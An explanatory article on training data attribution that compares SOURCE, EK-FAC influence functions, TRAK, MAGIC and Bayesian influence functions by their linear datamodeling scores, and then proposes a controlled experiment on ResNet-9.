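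Removing many images at once makes the signal much larger. If each of 50,000 images has an effect of 0.001 in a random direction, the total effect varies between random halves of the data with a standard deviation of about 0.11, slightly more than the seed noise in a single run. This is why the linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses large subsets.

Seed noise still limits the LDS. With these numbers and one run per subset, even a perfect estimate would have a Pearson correlation of only about 0.75 with the measured outputs. Averaging 20 runs per subset would raise the limit to 0.98. Bae, Lin and colleagues found that averaging more runs raised scores, especially for the better methods. An LDS of 0.4 in one paper may therefore reflect a better estimate than an LDS of 0.5 in another that averaged more runs.

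Their experiments also suggest that noise is the main problem with single removals. For neural networks, the correlation fell sharply for every method when they removed only one example. For linear and logistic regressions solved exactly, where retraining has only one possible outcome, influence functions did better as the removed set got smaller, and the correlation was high for a single removal.

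### Following the path of training

Bae, Lin and colleagues' own method, SOURCE, accounts for how the network reached its final parameters. It approximates a calculation known as unrolled differentiation. Let $\delta_k$ be the estimated difference that removing example $i$ has made to the parameters by step $k$. If the example would have appeared in the next batch of $B$ examples, then

$$\delta_{k+1}=(I-\eta H_k)\,\delta_k+\frac{\eta}{B}\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta_k).$$

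The first term carries the existing difference forward and shrinks it in directions where the loss curves upwards. The last term restores the update that the example would have caused. The calculation doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, and it can distinguish an example seen on the first day of training from one seen on the last. But it requires the parameters from every training step. Bae, Lin and colleagues knew of no case where it had been applied exactly to a network with more than 300,000 parameters.

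SOURCE divides training into a few segments and assumes that the average gradient and Hessian stay constant within each. For a segment of $K$ steps, the gradient's component along a direction with curvature $h$ is then multiplied by

$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta Kh}}{h}.$$

SOURCE scales the gradient in each direction by a factor that depends on the curvature $h$. Where curvature is high, the factor is close to $1/h$, as in an influence function. Where it is low, the factor is close to $\eta K$, the total distance that a constant unit gradient would move the parameters. With one segment, SOURCE behaves like an influence function with damping of about $1/(\eta K)$, which doesn't need tuning. With several segments, it also multiplies the effect of an early segment by $e^{-\eta Kh}$ for each later one, because later training partly undoes earlier learning.

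The experiments used three segments and six checkpoints, with EK-FAC to approximate the curvature. This setup takes about six times as much computation as computing an EK-FAC influence function.

### EK-FAC and TRAK on the same networks

Bae, Lin and colleagues compared SOURCE with EK-FAC influence functions, TRAK and several other methods. The clearest results are for a three-layer fully connected network trained on about 6,000 Fashion-MNIST images. To compute the LDS, they trained ten networks on each of 100 random halves of the data.

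| Method | LDS, one model | LDS, ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of last-layer activations | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Gradient products over checkpoints (TracIn) | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| EK-FAC influence function | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

EK-FAC scores clearly higher than TRAK in this test, and it still scores higher with one model than TRAK does with ten. Averaging over ten models more than triples TRAK's score, so much of TRAK's reported accuracy comes from ensembling.

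The settings may explain some of it. TRAK compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers, and there were about 6,000 training images, or fewer than two per dimension. That may be too few for a single model, since smaller ensembles work best with fewer dimensions.

The EK-FAC baseline may have been at a disadvantage too. Its damping was $10^{-8}$, chosen to be close to TRAK's value of zero. SOURCE's built-in damping with one segment, calculated from the learning rate, momentum and number of training steps, would be about 0.002, nearly 200,000 times as much. Given how much damping affected the LDS in Wang, Deng and colleagues' tests, some of SOURCE's advantage over EK-FAC could come from better damping rather than from following the path of training.

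Other tests show the benefit of following the training process more clearly. When Bae, Lin and colleagues corrupted 30% of the labels and trained for only three epochs, influence functions did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did best. SOURCE also did well for networks trained on one dataset and then another, such as digits at several angles followed by digits at a new angle. Influence functions and TRAK cannot separate the two stages, so these methods had to treat all the data as one set.

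Across the main tasks, which included BERT and GPT-2, SOURCE had the highest LDS with a single model. It also had the highest LDS with ten models, except for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. On that task, it was still the best at finding training images whose removal made the network misclassify a test image. TRAK has no score for GPT-2 because no public version for language modelling was available.

Practical TRAK, like EK-FAC, is close to a Gauss-Newton influence function, so these results don't rank the kernel approach against the inverse-Hessian approach. The main difference is that EK-FAC assumes a structure for each layer, while TRAK projects the gradients randomly. Neither score uses the exact kernel removal formula.

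The quality of the approximation can matter more than the choice between neural tangent kernel and inverse-Hessian methods. EK-FAC did so much worse than ASTRA on ResNet-9 that a low score for EK-FAC on that network is weak evidence about inverse-Hessian methods in general.

### Differentiating through training exactly

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, show how much better an estimate can be if it avoids these approximations. They fix the initial weights and the order of the data, so that a given dataset always produces the same model. They call this single-model attribution. In the usual setting, the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat f$ for a model output $f$ is

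$$\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(f),$$

where the variance comes from the seeds, and no attribution method can reduce it. With the seeds fixed, the variance is zero and a perfect prediction becomes possible.

MAGIC gives each training example a weight $w_j$, equal to 1 in the original run, and treats the final output as a function of all the weights. It then predicts the output after removing a set $S$ as

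$$f(\mathbf 1)-\sum_{j\in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_j}.$$

MAGIC makes the same first-order approximation as an influence function but computes the derivative differently. An influence function gets it from the Hessian at the end of training, while MAGIC applies the chain rule backwards through every training step. MAGIC can also account for Adam's running averages, which a formula based only on the final parameters leaves out.

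Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets containing 1% of the training data, retrained, and compared the resulting losses with the predictions of MAGIC and two existing methods, TRAK and EK-FAC. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for the existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes correctly, whereas the existing methods' predictions had to be rescaled for the plots.

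This is strong evidence that the first-order approximation isn't the main source of error in influence estimates for small random removals. If it were, MAGIC would fail too. Most of the other methods' error must come from how they approximate the derivative or from estimating a different quantity.

The baselines, TRAK and influence functions, look worse here than they might elsewhere because neither is meant to predict how one particular run, with its own seed, would have turned out. TRAK predicts average behaviour over many training runs, and an influence function describes a local adjustment. The language-model results don't favour either baseline, since both were near chance.

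MAGIC requires training to be smooth, meaning that a slight change in the examples' weights changes the derivative only slightly. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training procedures aren't smooth, although they can often be modified to be. MAGIC also needs a separate backward calculation for each output of interest, while EK-FAC and TRAK can reuse most of their work. And 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, so the test could miss a large error for one isolated image, where the leverage correction matters most.

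Even exact derivatives leave out interactions between examples. Suppose a model can answer a question only if it has seen two facts. Removing either fact makes it fail, so the sum of the two individual effects is twice the actual effect of removing both. If either fact alone is enough, removing just one has no effect, so the sum is zero even though the model fails when both are removed.

In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) fitted predictors directly to the results of training on different subsets of the data. When they fine-tuned a model on facts, an additive predictor had an $R^2$ of 0.579 on new subsets, and one that allowed interactions reached 0.668. Additive predictors did far better on random halves of CIFAR-10, so how accurate a method that adds up scores can be depends on the task.

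### Sampling instead of inverting

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* avoids the inverse Hessian in another way. The method lets the parameters move randomly around their trained values and records which losses rise and fall together. More precisely, it samples parameters from

$$p(\theta)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_{j=1}^{n}L(z_j,\theta)-\frac\gamma2\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2\Big)$$

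and estimates the effect of removing example $i$ as the covariance of two losses:

$$I(z_i,z_{\text{test}})\approx\operatorname{Cov}\big(L(z_i,\theta),L(z_{\text{test}},\theta)\big).$$

If the summed loss is quadratic along one direction, with curvature $h$, the sampled parameter has variance $1/(h+\gamma)$. Two losses with slopes $g_i$ and $g_{\text{test}}$ then have covariance $g_ig_{\text{test}}/(h+\gamma)$, which is the influence function with damping $\gamma$. Flat directions need no special treatment because the $\gamma$ term keeps the parameters from drifting away.

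The covariance also includes effects that an influence function leaves out. An influence function gives a score of zero to any example the model fits exactly. For a linear model with squared loss, the Bayesian version gives that example a score of half the squared covariance between the training and test outputs. This score is never negative, so a mislabeled image that the model fits exactly could look helpful but never harmful. The score reflects how much the example reduces the model's uncertainty, much like Tailor and colleagues' information loss.

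The sampling method draws samples by taking ordinary gradient steps with added noise and a pull towards the trained parameters. At each draw, it runs every training and test example under consideration through the network. A thousand draws therefore require a thousand forward passes over these examples, but no separate backward pass for each one. The method suits a small number of examples, or influence between individual tokens, where one set of draws gives the influence between every pair of tokens. EK-FAC is more efficient for many queries over whole sequences because it can reuse its initial fit. The sampling method also works for any differentiable network, while EK-FAC covers only linear and convolutional layers.

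The paper reports that this method often predicted retraining better than strong influence-function baselines, and that its LDS was stable over a wide range of settings. The theoretical support is less solid, because sampling accurately around a deep network's parameters is difficult and there is no rigorous rule for choosing $\gamma$ or the temperature, which sets how widely the parameters move. Changing either one also changes the quantity being estimated, since both are part of its definition. The samples also stay near one trained network, so the cold-start problem remains.

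### The missing comparison

None of the experiments described so far compares the exact kernel removal formula with an accurately solved inverse-Hessian estimate on a deep network. Zhang and Zhang compared only the kernel formula with retraining, and only on two-layer networks. Both of Sun and Valaee's versions include the leverage correction, so neither study can show what the correction adds in a deep network.

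A controlled test is possible with existing tools. One could train ResNet-9 with squared loss and a single output on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images of cats and dogs. The kernel matrix would take up 0.8 gigabytes at double precision, which is small enough to invert directly. One could then compute four estimates from the trained network's gradients, using the same $\lambda$ for each.

| Estimate | What it adds to the comparison |
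|---|---|
| Damped Gauss-Newton influence function, solved accurately | The baseline |
| The same estimate divided by $1-h_i$ | The leverage correction |
| Exact kernel removal with the trained kernel | The kernel regression's errors in place of the network's |
| Exact kernel removal with the initial kernel | Gradients from before training |

The ground truth would need to include retraining results for both small random subsets and single isolated images, because large subsets hide errors in leverage. If each run were as fast as those of Ilyas and colleagues, one GPU could complete 2,000 runs in less than ten hours. The single images would need many more seeds, but testing only the images with the largest estimated effects under any of the four methods would keep the number of runs manageable.
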